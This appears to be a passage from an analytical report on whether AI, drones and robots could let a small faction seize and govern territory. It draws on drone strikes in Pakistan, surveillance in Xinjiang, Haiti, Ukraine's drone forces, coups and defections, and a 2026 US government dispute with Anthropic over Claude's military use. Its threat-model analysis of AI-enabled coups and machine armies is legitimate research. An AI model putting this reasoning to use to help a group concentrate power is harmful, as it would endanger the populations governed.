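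Patrick Johnston and Anoop Sarbahi studied Pakistan's tribal areas week by week from 2007 to 2011. They found that militants carried out fewer and less deadly attacks where drones had struck, and also killed fewer tribal elders, whom they often targeted for helping the government. Asfandyar Mir, who interviewed people on several sides of the drone campaign, argued that it badly damaged al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban. Militants stopped using phones, avoided meetings and suspected one another of spying. In a related study, he and Dylan Moore estimated that the programme reduced the number of attacks in the affected area by 9 to 13 a month.

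Anouk Rigterink compared strikes that killed a militant leader with strikes that targeted a leader and missed. Luck often decides whether a strike hits, so the comparison is close to an experiment. She found that groups carried out more attacks after losing a leader. The increase was statistically significant in three of the following six months, when it ranged from about 48 to 70 per cent. She attributes it to new leaders having trouble controlling their men.

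These results conflict less than they seem to, because Johnston and Sarbahi looked at places, Rigterink at organisations, and Mir and Moore at the programme as a whole. Fear of drones could reduce violence across a district over several years, even if the death of a particular leader sets off a burst of attacks by his followers.

None of these studies measured who governed the tribal areas. The strikes made it dangerous to be a militant commander there, but they did not give Pakistan's government control. In 2014, after ten years of strikes, the government still had to send about 30,000 soldiers to retake North Waziristan, where many of the strikes had taken place, and about a million people fled.

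The campaign also used informers. Mir thinks that it worked when the United States had detailed knowledge of the population and could act on leads quickly. Some of that knowledge came from intercepted calls, and some came from Pakistani intelligence and people on the ground. The militants evidently believed that residents were informing on them, since they killed many whom they accused of spying. A faction with excellent drones but no such sources would have struggled to tell militants from other residents, because many ordinary men in the region also had beards and rifles.

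### Cameras and phones instead of informers

People who think robot armies could hold territory have a good objection to this evidence, all of which predates modern AI. Phone records can show that a new handset has arrived in a village and spends every night in one house. Cameras can recognise faces, and software can monitor thousands of calls at once, as Ukrainian programs already do with Russian radio traffic. A language model could then combine the results into a file on every adult in the district.

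Sensors might even work better than informers where the two sides are evenly matched, because fear keeps residents there from talking. If enough cameras and phone masts survived, a faction could in principle identify its enemies in the villages where that is now hardest.

Active opponents are rare, so mistaken identifications can easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose 1,000 people in a region of one million secretly help the rival. Software that identified 95 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else would list about 950 helpers and nearly 10,000 innocent people. If drones killed everyone on the list, more than nine in ten of the dead would not have helped the rival. Residents would soon notice that staying out of trouble did not protect them, as residents had in Vietnam.

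Reducing the false alarms to one in 1,000 would leave about as many innocent people on the list as helpers. This is much better, though still a terrible basis for killing people. Human informers also make mistakes, and some lie to settle a quarrel. But an officer can question an informer, ask a second neighbour and release the man if the accusation turns out to be unfounded. The faction could also treat the software's list as leads, and it would then need people to follow them up. Better AI could do some of the questioning by phone. It would still have to learn to recognise helpers from confirmed cases, and a faction that has just arrived has very few.

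Mobile phones have already brought some of this surveillance to civil wars, with conflicting results. Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann found that insurgent violence in Iraq fell where phone companies extended their coverage. The network may have helped American forces intercept calls, but it also let residents report insurgents without being seen talking to a soldier. Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach, however, found that violence in Africa was more likely in areas with coverage, probably because phones helped rebels organise. A rival can also disrupt the network. In Afghanistan, the Taliban threatened phone companies until they switched off masts at night, because it believed foreign troops were using the network to track its fighters.

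### What surveillance took in Xinjiang

China has gone further than any other government in using sensors and software to control a population it distrusts. In Xinjiang, a region of about 24 million people where many Uyghurs resent Chinese rule, the authorities greatly expanded surveillance from 2016. They installed facial-recognition cameras, inspected phones and collected DNA, alongside the drone flights and mass internment that Schwartz and colleagues mention.

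A system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform gathered the data and produced lists of people to investigate. According to a leaked government bulletin from June 2017, it flagged 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in one week. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and arrested another 706. They locked up two-thirds of the people on the list within days, which suggests that they spent little time checking for mistakes.

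The government hired people on a huge scale at the same time. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted advertisements for about 100,000 police and other security jobs in the year to July 2017. If the government filled them all, it added about four people per 1,000 residents to a region that already had a large police force. It built about 7,500 small police stations, often a few hundred metres apart in the cities. It also sent more than a million officials to stay with Uyghur and other Muslim families, eat with them and report on whether they prayed.

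Much of the platform's information came from these people. Human Rights Watch examined the police app that fed it and found forms in which officers entered details such as a person's height, car and religious habits. Officers filled in many of these forms at checkpoints or on home visits, and the software sent them instructions on where to go next.

Xinjiang is nevertheless strong evidence that surveillance can help to suppress opposition that most residents would support. There has been hardly any organised violence against the government there since 2017. A faction might also need fewer people than China used. China's system predates today's AI, which could do much of the form-filling, and China may have used more people than it needed because it also wanted to change how Uyghurs lived.

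But China already had a working state in Xinjiang and no armed rival there, so technicians could install cameras without being shot at. A small faction would have to do the same work during a war, without a million officials to send into people's homes.

### Haiti's drones and gangs

Haiti was almost the reverse case, because its government had drones but very few personnel. Gangs had seized up to 90 per cent of the capital, Port-au-Prince, a city of about three million. The country had roughly one police officer per 1,000 residents, less than half the American peacetime figure that Quinlivan used as a minimum. In March 2025 a government task force began attacking the gangs with small explosive drones, and it worked with a private security company run by the American Erik Prince.

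Human Rights Watch counted more than 1,200 deaths from the strikes by late January 2026, including at least 17 children. In September 2025 an attack on a gang leader's gathering in the Cité Soleil district killed at least eight children. Gang leaders had to hide and move more carefully, but the best-known survived, and gangs still held most of the capital in early 2026.

Haiti's government had an advantage that a loyal faction might lack, because most residents hated the people it was trying to kill. In 2023, crowds lynched hundreds of suspected gang members. But informing on a gang was still dangerous, because the police could not protect people who called them. If a drone killed the gunman at a roadblock, the gang could have another collecting the toll within hours.

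After six months of drone strikes, foreign governments concluded that fighting Haiti's gangs required more people on the ground. On 30 September 2025, the UN Security Council authorised a force of 5,500 soldiers and police to replace a Kenyan-led mission that had never had more than about 1,000 of its planned 2,500 people.

Drones were only partly to blame for what went wrong in Haiti. The state was close to collapse, and its task force had far fewer than 5,000 drones and few cameras or phone analysts to help it decide where to send them. A richer faction with better intelligence could do more damage, but it would still need people to guard the roadblock after the gang had left.

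### Finding people and governing them

Even a faction that knew exactly who supported the enemy would still have to collect taxes and settle disputes. Residents who obey only when they think a drone is watching will hide their earnings and won't repair anything they don't own.

After Myanmar's 2021 coup, so many households refused to pay their electricity bills that soldiers began to accompany the workers who came to collect the money or cut off the power. The army had fighter jets and was willing to kill, but it still had to send men with rifles from door to door to deal with unpaid bills.

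A faction could automate some of that work without shooting anyone. A prepaid meter cuts off electricity to a household that doesn't pay, without anyone having to visit. A faction that controlled the banks and phone companies could deduct taxes from people's accounts and freeze the money of anyone who defied it. This may be a more realistic way for a small group to govern an unwilling city than stationing robots on every corner, because residents would depend on the faction's networks every day.

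Control through payment and electricity networks would work best in a rich city and worst in the kind of place where most civil wars happen. A farmer with a well, a generator and a cash income has little to fear from a frozen account. The networks would also become targets. Sudan's RSF has repeatedly blacked out cities that it could not capture, and a faction that collected taxes through electricity meters would lose that revenue whenever a rival's drone knocked out the substation.

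## Whether a small faction could supply and repair a robotic force

Knocking out a substation would stop a faction's machines from charging unless somebody kept a generator fuelled. Even if every weapon could kill without a human decision, the force would still depend on hundreds of mechanics and drivers.

In 2013 an online discussion of a talk by the novelist Daniel Suarez turned into an argument over this distinction. Suarez had warned that killer robots would let a few people concentrate enormous power. One participant agreed, and estimated that the operators of a robot army in the United States would equal only 0.22 per cent of the Americans fit for military service, or 0.44 per cent including maintenance and logistics. The larger figure is still about 528,000 people.

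A critic replied that software could already decide when to shoot, but not where to send the weapon, its fuel and its ammunition. Software has since become much better at planning, so the objection is now weaker for decisions about supplies, but it still holds for loading and hauling them.

### Forcing the technicians to work

The participant answered that the robots' owner could use them to coerce the maintenance and logistics workers. Suppose a leader orders the technicians at a base to arm its drones and threatens to have those drones shoot anyone who refuses. The drones can carry out the threat only if the technicians have already charged and loaded them. He could use drones from another base, but then he would need the technicians there to cooperate, and he would have started a civil war inside his own force. The critic also asked why this should work any better with drones than with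 rifles.

A leader can use threats to make mechanics show up, but threats are much less effective at making them work carefully. If a mechanic leaves a connector loose, the drone may not fail until it is in the air, and the failure may be mistaken for jamming. Killing the mechanic as punishment would leave the faction with one fewer person to make repairs.

Coercion can sometimes get weapons built. Nazi Germany forced concentration camp prisoners to build V-2 rockets in tunnels near Nordhausen, and it fired thousands of the rockets. But the SS supplied guards, German engineers ran the production line, and inspectors checked the work. A small faction would also need guards, engineers and inspectors, or machines that could replace them.

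The threat would be more credible if the guarding machines could run for weeks without the workers' help. It would also help the leader if the work was simple, if software could inspect every repair, or if the workers had families in the town and nowhere else to go. Workers who all hated him might still obey if they didn't trust one another, much as soldiers do in a successful coup.

The participant also suggested that a few people with a few drones could force a larger group to operate more drones, and that the force could keep growing this way. This depends heavily on how many workers each machine needs compared with how many it can control. If each machine needs two workers and can control ten, then ten captive workers can support five machines, which can control fifty workers. If each machine needs ten workers and can control only two, the leader needs willing people for most of the work.

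### The people behind a large drone

The best published figures are for large American drones, and most are about ten years old. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists the jobs needed to watch one area for 24 hours with four aircraft, which add up to 212 people.

| Job | People |
|---|---|
| Pilots | 14 |
| Sensor operators | 14 |
| Mission coordinators | 10 |
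| Video and signals intelligence staff | 42 |
| Weapons and tactics staff | 16 |
| Maintenance staff | 77 |
| Leadership | 39 |
| Total | 212 |

Only 28 of them fly the aircraft or work the sensors. If software took over those jobs and all the coordination, intelligence and tactical work, 116 maintenance staff and leaders would remain, more than half the total. A smaller team would need fewer leaders, but having a computer fly the aircraft wouldn't reduce the repairs it needs.

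Other counts are similar. *Apples and Oranges*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives figures of about 170 people for a Predator or Reaper drone patrol and about 260 for a patrol by the larger Global Hawk, including some 160 who analyse its images. The U.S. Air Force said its 60 daily Predator and Reaper patrols relied on thousands of people from more than 30 career fields, including weather forecasters. Even the well-funded Air Force had trouble finding crews. In *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, the GAO, the US Congress's watchdog, told it to keep better track of whether it was recruiting and retaining enough of them.

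These totals do not show that a drone needs more people than a crewed aircraft for the same work. In the 2013 discussion, the critic pointed out that an F-16 fighter needed fewer than 100 people per mission, while a Predator needed 168. Another participant answered that the 168 people kept the Predator aloft for a whole day, whereas an F-16 mission lasts a few hours. Hours overhead matter most for watching a town, so the drone may well save labour.

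Even so, if each patrol takes 212 people, a faction of 300 could keep watch over one area, with 88 people left for everything else. It could use smaller crews if it accepted worse intelligence and more crashes.

### Drone forces in Ukraine

A few people can operate a small drone from a cellar, without a runway. But they rely on technicians to prepare the drones, adjust them when jamming changes and repair them in workshops behind the front, and on drivers to bring batteries and munitions. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025), writing for LSE IDEAS, a foreign policy think tank, argue that this "crew" deserves more attention than it gets. Comparable counts of the staff behind each small drone are hard to find, so the size of whole drone forces has to serve as a guide.

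Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said that Russia had 100,000 people in drone units on 1 April 2026 and 114,000 by early May, and he thought the number could reach 168,000 by the end of the year (Buderatskyi and Protz, 2026, *Russia plans to expand UAV units to a force of 168,000 troops*). Russia may not reach that number. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said Russia had recruited only 14,500 people on contract for these units since January, about 21 per cent of its annual plan (*In field of FPV drones, Defence Forces outnumber Russian Federation*, Censor.NET). Both men command forces fighting Russia, but the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service also reports that Russia is building its drone units on the "mass army" principle, whereas Andreski's readers might have expected such weapons to make mass armies unnecessary.

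Ukraine's own figures are more encouraging for a small faction. Brovdi's branch makes up 2.5 per cent of the armed forces and caused about a third of Russian losses over twelve months, according to RBC-Ukraine's report of his Reuters interview. An earlier briefing, in the President of Ukraine's *Development of the Unmanned Systems Forces and Domestic Drone Production*, put the branch at 2 per cent of the forces and credited it with 35 per cent of the destruction and damage.

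The branch was reporting on itself, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. A small number of people with drones can evidently do a large share of the killing. However, they work behind infantry who keep the enemy away, and they use drones made by other people. If Ukraine's armed forces number about 900,000, then 2.5 per cent is 22,500 people, 75 times as many as a faction of 300.

Drone crews are also targets, and a small faction would struggle to replace them. Syrskyi said Ukrainian units had struck around 10,000 Russian drone operators' positions in May.

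### An illustrative sum

The figures in this sum are made up to show how support staff affect the size of a force. They are not estimates for any real army. Suppose that holding a region takes 20,000 people, as the rule of 20 per 1,000 implies for a population of one million, and that machines take over 90 per cent of the work. They replace 18,000 people, and 2,000 remain. If the machines need 0.2 of a supporter for each person they replace, the total is

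2,000 + (18,000 × 0.2) = 2,000 + 3,600 = 5,600 people.

With better machines that need only 0.05 of a supporter per replaced person, the total is 2,000 + 900 = 2,900.

| Work that machines take over | Supporters per person replaced | People not replaced | Supporters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2 | 2,000 | 3,600 | 5,600 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 2,000 | 900 | 2,900 |
| 90% | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
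| 99% | 0.2 | 200 | 3,960 | 4,160 |
| 99% | 0.05 | 200 | 990 | 1,190 |

A leader who could never find 20,000 reliable people might find 5,600, so machines would help him a great deal. But the jobs that still need people soon account for most of the people he needs. In the second row, 2,000 of the 2,900 people do jobs that machines have not taken over, and even machines that never broke down would save only another 900. Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. The remaining jobs are also likely to be the hardest to automate, because a faction would automate the easy ones first.

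With only 300 people, the faction would have to automate 98.5 per cent of the work even if its machines needed no support. If it automated 99 per cent, it could spare only one person to support the machines for about every 200 people they replaced.

At the checkpoints in the captured town, 160 people filled 48 posts around the clock, so a robot able to fill one post would replace just over three people. A ratio of 0.2 would then mean two supporters for every three robots, and 0.05 would mean one for every six. The supporters include drivers and programmers as well as mechanics. The assault near Lyptsi used about three people per drone. Routine guarding should take fewer, but one person for every six robots would still be a large improvement on the Lyptsi figure.

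### Machines that wear out and go out of date

If the faction's 5,000 drones were all one-way attack drones and it used 50 a day, they would last 100 days. In *Drones*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, Tollast (2025) cites a typical success rate of 30 per cent for first-person-view drones, which would give the faction 1,500 successful attacks. Terminal guidance could more than double that number. Tollast also calculates that the 3,000 such drones that Britain delivered in 2025 and the 10,000 that the US military ordered that year would last only several days at the rate Ukraine loses them.

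Drones also go out of date, because opponents learn to jam them or shoot them down. By one account in Tollast's paper, programmers changed the software on one Chinese manufacturer's drones 40 times in two years of war. Some Western suppliers took months to deliver changes that Ukrainian crews needed at once, which helped discourage the crews from using Western drones. More recently, Russia has turned to jet-powered attack drones that can outrun most of Ukraine's interceptors. A faction relying on a captured arsenal would therefore need programmers and radio engineers as well as spare parts if its enemy could adapt, though old drones might work for years against a militia without jammers.

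Some munitions are much harder to replace than small drones, and even a friendly supplier may have to supply another war as well. Ukraine makes millions of drones but depends on its allies for Patriot missiles, which it needs to defend against ballistic missiles. Welsch, in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIV*, reports that Germany's latest delivery in early 2026 contained only five, and that the war between the United States and Iran was making the shortage worse.

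Small drones use little electricity, and a faction could charge them from generators. Radars, workshops and a city full of cameras need much more. Russia attacked Ukraine's grid 5,796 times between 2022 and early 2026 and killed at least 247 energy workers, according to Welsch. Ukraine could restore power because workers kept repairing the grid, many under the threat of another strike. Repair workers would have considerable leverage over a faction that had very few of them.

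### From many local workers to a few foreign suppliers

A faction could depend less on local workers by buying finished machines, parts and services from abroad, but it would then depend on the sellers. China supplies about 80 per cent of the world market for small multirotor drones and their components, according to Tollast. In December 2024 the Chinese authorities held back batteries from Skydio, an American drone maker. Parts from other countries can cost up to ten times as much as Chinese ones.

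Even large states have trouble escaping this dependence. China supplied nearly 90 per cent of the critical technology that Russia obtained despite Western sanctions, up from 80 per cent a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026). FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, reports that nearly 97 per cent of Ukrainian drone producers named China as a primary source of imports. CSIS's *Why China’s UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine’s Negotiating Power* argues that control of drone parts gives China influence over both the fighting and any peace talks.

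On 18 November 2026 China began to require export licences for more drone engines, radio modules, speed controllers and motors. The rules let officials in Beijing slow or stop particular shipments without banning the exports outright. The Kyiv Independent's *China tightens export controls on components for Russian drones* quotes Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, who welcomed the rules but said they covered "only part of what matters for Russian weapons".

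Communications can depend on even fewer people. According to the Institute for the Study of War, by January 2026 Russian forces were fitting drones with terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, which let them strike farther behind the front. SpaceX had not authorised this use, and at the start of February it blocked the Russian terminals, while Ukraine checked every legitimate user against an approved list. Welsch reports that Russian coordination suffered immediately and that Ukrainian troops took advantage to gain ground in the south. A Ukrainian commander estimated that Russian drone attacks became 20 to 40 per cent less effective that month. He thought Russia might find substitutes within one or two months but would not match Starlink's efficiency for three to five years.

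His estimate may be too high, and Ukraine was attacking at the same time. Even so, one company's decision disrupted an army of hundreds of thousands. A strike by clerks or mechanics can have a similar effect, but many of them have to take the risk together, whereas a supplier can act alone and from a safe distance.

This leverage has limits. Many drone parts also go into civilian products, so smugglers can find them, and a customer with time and money can develop alternatives. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) says that nearly all of Ukraine's drones relied on Chinese components in the first year of the war, but that the share had fallen to about 38 per cent by 2025. FDD's much higher figure concerns where firms get their imports, which may explain the difference. Fulco likewise reported in October 2026, in *Ukraine Cuts Chinese Drone Dependence, But Critical Gaps Remain*, that the dependence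 had fallen sharply but that some essential parts were still hard to replace at the necessary scale and cost. But Ukraine has a large industry and rich allies, and a faction holding one province would probably have neither.

A faction might still prefer to depend on foreign suppliers. It could pay one patron with gold, oil or the use of a port, which may be easier than satisfying thousands of workers. The patron may not care how the faction treats residents. Sudan's RSF has kept fighting with the help of such a patron. Foreign suppliers can restrain a small faction, but they won't necessarily do so to benefit the people it rules.

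### Factories without workers

Forethought's scenarios include AI systems and robots that make weapons without a large human workforce. If automated factories could also make their own parts and repair themselves, a faction would need few local workers and few foreign suppliers. It would still need raw materials, energy and a safe place to build.

There is little public evidence from 2025 or 2026 of weapons factories coming close to running with almost no workers. Anduril, an American maker of autonomous weapons, announced in January 2025 that its planned Arsenal-1 factory in Ohio would create about 4,000 jobs. Some factories in other industries run for long periods with almost nobody inside, but they usually rely on engineers and suppliers elsewhere and make large numbers of a product that seldom changes. Drone makers have to keep changing their product. Syrskyi said Ukraine could have used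 many more ground robots than it had in the first months of 2026.

The labour shortage in Ukraine's drone industry is mainly among specialists and managers. iDNES.cz's *Ukrajinské zbrojovky brzdí nedostatek odborníků. Firmy hledají i mezi důchodci*, a Czech account of a Bloomberg report, says that firms can still find welders and assemblers but struggle to find hardware developers, radio specialists, explosives chemists and production managers. Firms often have only a few weeks to modify a drone. One firm lost its head of production to a competitor that tripled his pay and covered his housing. Another says it can teach newcomers basic production skills within weeks.

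Robots that assembled drones would therefore replace the people who are easiest to find. AI that could redesign a radio or plan a production line would help a faction more, and it may arrive sooner because much of that work happens on a computer. This is the best reason to think Ukraine's experience will soon be out of date. Somebody would still have to test each new design outdoors against the enemy's latest jammers.

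Automating one factory also does little to reduce its need for parts from other factories. In April 2026 the European Commission let Ukraine use EU loan money for drones with a higher share of parts from outside the approved supplier countries. It accepted that Ukrainian and European manufacturers could not supply enough in time, according to CNA's *China’s grip on drone components complicates Europe’s defence self-reliance*. The Financial Times reported that the exception allowed Ukraine to buy Chinese components. If the European Union could not replace those parts quickly, a single province has little chance of doing so without technology far more advanced than today's.

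A factory is also hard to hide or move. Welsch thinks Ukrainian strikes on Russian suppliers probably explain why Russia launched fewer long-range drones in early 2026 than in the summer of 2025. He also cites the missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann, who doubts that attacks on large plants cause lasting disruption unless the attacker keeps repeating them. In a civil war, nearby rivals could repeat their attacks with cheap drones. A faction that had already disarmed its rivals could build its factory without facing such attacks from them.

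## Whether machines end the problem of defection or move it

A leader who has disarmed his rivals can still lose his force to the people who run it. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders such as officers and ministers removed 205 of them, while popular uprisings removed 32. Soldiers who could never defect would protect a dictator from most of this danger. But if he replaces soldiers with machines, the people who control the machines may still turn against him, out of ambition or conscience.

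### Why soldiers obey, and when they stop

Svolik explains why the people who protect a ruler can also threaten him. A ruler who expects mass unrest must give soldiers weapons, money and some independence to suppress it, and they can then use all three to make demands. A ruler with few enemies can avoid this by keeping the army weak. A ruler in constant danger of revolt usually gives the army what it wants, so the army has little reason to overthrow him. Svolik expects open military intervention mostly between these extremes, when the army is strong enough to make demands and the ruler is still tempted to refuse them.

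A ruler with robots would have to bargain with the people who commanded and maintained them instead of with thousands of soldiers, and those people could ask for a lot.

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) argues that the outcome of a coup depends on what officers expect one another to do. It rejects two common explanations, that the stronger side wins, as in a battle, and that the more popular side wins, as in an election. Singh interviewed participants in Ghana's many coups and compiled data on 471 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000. About two-thirds of the attempts led by top commanders succeeded, compared with fewer than a third of those from the lowest ranks.

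Top commanders have an advantage in a coup partly because they can call a meeting. In the AXRP interview, Davidson describes a tactic from Singh's book in which the plotters gather the senior officers and announce that everyone present has agreed to a coup. If nobody objects, each officer leaves believing that the others support it.

This bluff wouldn't work on the machines themselves. A robot ordered to defend a ministry would not stand aside because of a radio announcement, and that could protect an elected government as well as a dictator. But the bluff could still work on the people who command the machines, and six commanders might be easier to bluff than sixty.

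### When soldiers side with a crowd

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 for *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). About 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. They argue that large, peaceful movements win partly because soldiers, police and officials stop supporting the government. A soldier may have a cousin in the crowd, and it is easier for him to refuse to shoot if nobody is shooting at him.

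Later work has weakened some of these claims. Alexei Anisin argued in 2020 that the data left out many campaigns and counted some with rioting as nonviolent, and that correcting this removes much of nonviolence's advantage. Chenoweth reported the same year that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, although violent ones did even worse. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because soldiers may change sides when they see that the movement is about to win.

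Security forces defected in only about half of the successful nonviolent campaigns. Others won because, for instance, strikes made the country too costly to run or foreign allies abandoned the government. Robot police would therefore take away one of a movement's best ways to win but leave others, at least while the economy still needed workers.

### Mosul, 2014

In June 2014 the Islamic State attacked Mosul, a city in northern Iraq with well over a million people. The first assault involved perhaps 1,500 to 2,000 fighters, who reportedly hoped only to hold a few districts briefly. According to a Reuters investigation later that year, Iraq officially had nearly 25,000 soldiers and police in the city, but the real number was 10,000 at best. Many of the rest were "ghost soldiers" who stayed at home or did not exist, and their pay went to their commanders.

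Fighting began on 6 June. On the night of 9 June two of Iraq's most senior generals left the western half of the city, and soldiers who saw or heard of it concluded that their leaders had abandoned them. Most of the garrison was gone by the next day. The residents were mainly Sunni Arabs, and many of them disliked the largely Shia army and did little to help it.

After taking Mosul in 2014, the Islamic State had about one fighter for every 1,000 residents, less than half the ratio in occupied Germany. It recruited locally, brought in more fighters and ordered municipal employees back to work. They continued to collect rubbish and run the water supply, and for about a year the Iraqi government kept paying many of their salaries, which the Islamic State taxed. Iraq and its allies needed about nine months and a force of roughly 100,000 to retake the city from several thousand defenders, who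 stayed and fought, unlike the Iraqi garrison in 2014.

### Afghanistan, 2021

In 2021 the Afghan government had about 300,000 soldiers and police on paper, and the Taliban had perhaps 75,000 fighters. Many of the government's men existed only on the payroll, so the two sides were much closer in size than those figures suggest, but the government's forces still had far better equipment and the only air force. The Taliban took the first provincial capital on 6 August and Kabul on 15 August.

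Many garrisons never fought a serious battle. Taliban commanders had spent months offering local officials and soldiers money or safe passage, often through village elders. Each surrender made the next garrison more likely to expect defeat, as happened in Syria three years later. SIGAR, the US government's watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, concluded that the American decision to withdraw troops and contractors was the most important single cause of the collapse. After that decision, soldiers no longer expected air support and supplies.

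The Taliban had 75,000 fighters, about two for every 1,000 Afghans. They announced an amnesty and told civil servants to return to work, but foreign aid had paid for about three-quarters of public spending, and much of that aid stopped. The United States also froze about $7 billion of the central bank's reserves. Many teachers and health workers went unpaid for months. The Taliban nevertheless kept the ministries open, collected customs duties and built up a much larger army and police force. They didn't think the fairly small force that had conquered the country was large enough to govern it.

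### If the defenders had been machines

Machines might have held Mosul longer. A robot at a checkpoint would not have fled when the generals did, so the attackers would have had to destroy thousands of robots or find a way around them. That might at least have given Iraq time to send reinforcements. This is a serious advantage, because both collapses spread through fear among people who might otherwise have been able to resist.

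Robots might not have removed the other causes of the defeat. A commander who takes the wages of absent soldiers could take the money for repairing broken robots, and his superiors might not learn how many worked until the day of the attack. The two generals at Mosul would still have left thousands of machines with nobody authorised to move them. Robots could have kept firing on standing orders, but somebody would have had to decide when to retreat, where to send the reserve and whether a crowd on a bridge was attackers or fleeing families.

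Afghanistan gives some direct evidence that a government relying on machines still depends on the people who maintain and operate them. Aircraft were the Afghan government's most important machines, and foreign contractors did much of the maintenance. Their departure left fewer aircraft fit to fly just as demand was rising. When the government fell, Afghan pilots flew dozens of aircraft to neighbouring countries, including 46 to Uzbekistan by that country's count.

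A local deal could also deliver more to the enemy if it included machines. A soldier who surrenders often goes home, and if he ever fights for the other side, it is only after some time. If a provincial commander handed over working robots and the authority to direct them, the winner could use them against the next province almost immediately. The Islamic State gained some of this advantage at Mosul. Iraq's prime minister later said the army had lost 2,300 armoured Humvees there, though the Islamic State still needed its own men to drive them.

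### A separate loyal force: Wagner in 2023

Rulers who distrust their army often build a second force and choose its commander for loyalty. Wagner, the mercenary group that fought for Russia in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries, depended on Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman who owed his fortune to President Vladimir Putin. Wagner gave Putin a force outside the regular army's chain of command. Putin later said the state had spent more than 86 billion roubles, about $1 billion, paying Wagner's fighters in the year to May 2023.

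Prigozhin quarrelled with the defence ministry over ammunition and then over its demand that Wagner's men sign contracts with it by 1 July 2023. On 23 June he announced a march against the ministry's leaders. His men took over the headquarters of Russia's southern military command in Rostov-on-Don without a fight, and a column of a few thousand drove to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow. Wagner's forces shot down several helicopters and a command aircraft, killing at least ten airmen. Most of the army neither joined nor stopped them. Prigozhin called off the march the next day under a deal that Belarus brokered, and he died in a plane crash two months later.

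Singh's theory helps explain why the mutiny got so far and then failed. Many soldiers were apparently waiting to see who would win. But no senior commander publicly backed Prigozhin, and General Sergei Surovikin, who was thought to be close to him, recorded a video on the first night urging Wagner to turn back.

If Wagner had been a robot force, its machines would have had no personal attachment to Prigozhin, and Putin could have tried to cancel his authority with an order. That would have helped Putin, as long as the machines accepted his order over Prigozhin's. But if Prigozhin had controlled day-to-day command, he would have had a force with no soldiers who might hesitate to shoot at Russian aircraft.

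### Who could still refuse

A leader who replaced most of his soldiers would still depend on several groups.

| People | What their refusal could do | What limits their power |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Stop the machines they control, or let targets escape | Autonomy lets the leader replace many of them |
| Technicians | Leave more of the force out of action each day | Threats, and robots that need few repairs |
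| Commanders with access | Stop a large part of the force at once, or take it to another side | They are few, so the leader can watch and pay them closely |
| Firms that supply AI models | Withhold new models, or cut off a service they run themselves | Other suppliers, and copies that the leader already has |
| Foreign patrons | End deliveries of parts, weapons or money | Other patrons, and their own interest in the leader's survival |

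If software can take over from an operator, he has less power to resist an order he dislikes than a rifleman would. A commander whose machines obey only him has more power than most officers do today, because he can change sides without having to persuade troops to come with him.

Suppose a faction needs either 20,000 soldiers or ten commanders with machines, and each person has a 2 per cent chance of defecting in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all ten commanders stay loyal that year is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 per cent, so the chance that at least one defects is about 18 per cent.

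| How the force is organised | Chance of at least one defection in a year | What the leader could lose |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 soldiers | Practically 100% | About 400 soldiers, or 2% of the force |
| Ten commanders, each with a tenth of the machines | 18% | At least a tenth of the force |
| Ten commanders, all of whom must approve an operation | 18% | The ability to use any of it |
| Ten commanders, any of whom can direct every machine | 18% | Possibly the whole force, to the person who defects |

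The average loss is 2 per cent a year in both of the first two rows, but the soldiers leave a few at a time, while the commanders' force loses nothing in most years and a large part in others. The leader can also do much more to keep ten commanders loyal than 20,000 soldiers. At $200 a month each, the soldiers cost $48 million a year. The same money would pay each commander $4.8 million, and the leader could have all ten watched.

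Soldiers seldom defect independently of one another, and this partly favours machines. At Mosul thousands of soldiers ran because others were running, so assuming that each soldier has a separate 2 per cent chance of defecting greatly understates how badly a human force can fail. The ten commanders of a machine force can also influence one another, but their leader has a better chance of noticing. He would probably have tighter control on most days than he would over a human army of the same strength, but a single betrayal would be more likely to lose him the war.

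Forethought points out that after an AI-enabled coup, a leader could replace even his allies with loyal machines. An ally who expected this would do better to defect while the leader still needed him, and a leader who foresaw the defection might move against his allies first. Either move could start a fight inside the faction before it had finished automating its army.

### A supplier that refused

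In 2026 the US Defense Department clashed with Anthropic over limits on the military use of Claude, the company's AI model. This is an example of a leading supplier refusing a government's demand and the government trying to punish it, though nobody has presented the dispute as part of a coup.

Most of the details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let them use it for purposes such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the defence department asked for a contract that would allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

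In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the department, not a company, makes military decisions. He said that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

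Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told Anthropic two days earlier that he had many other vendors. He threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Defense Department and some others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth also told military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic. Within hours, Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon.

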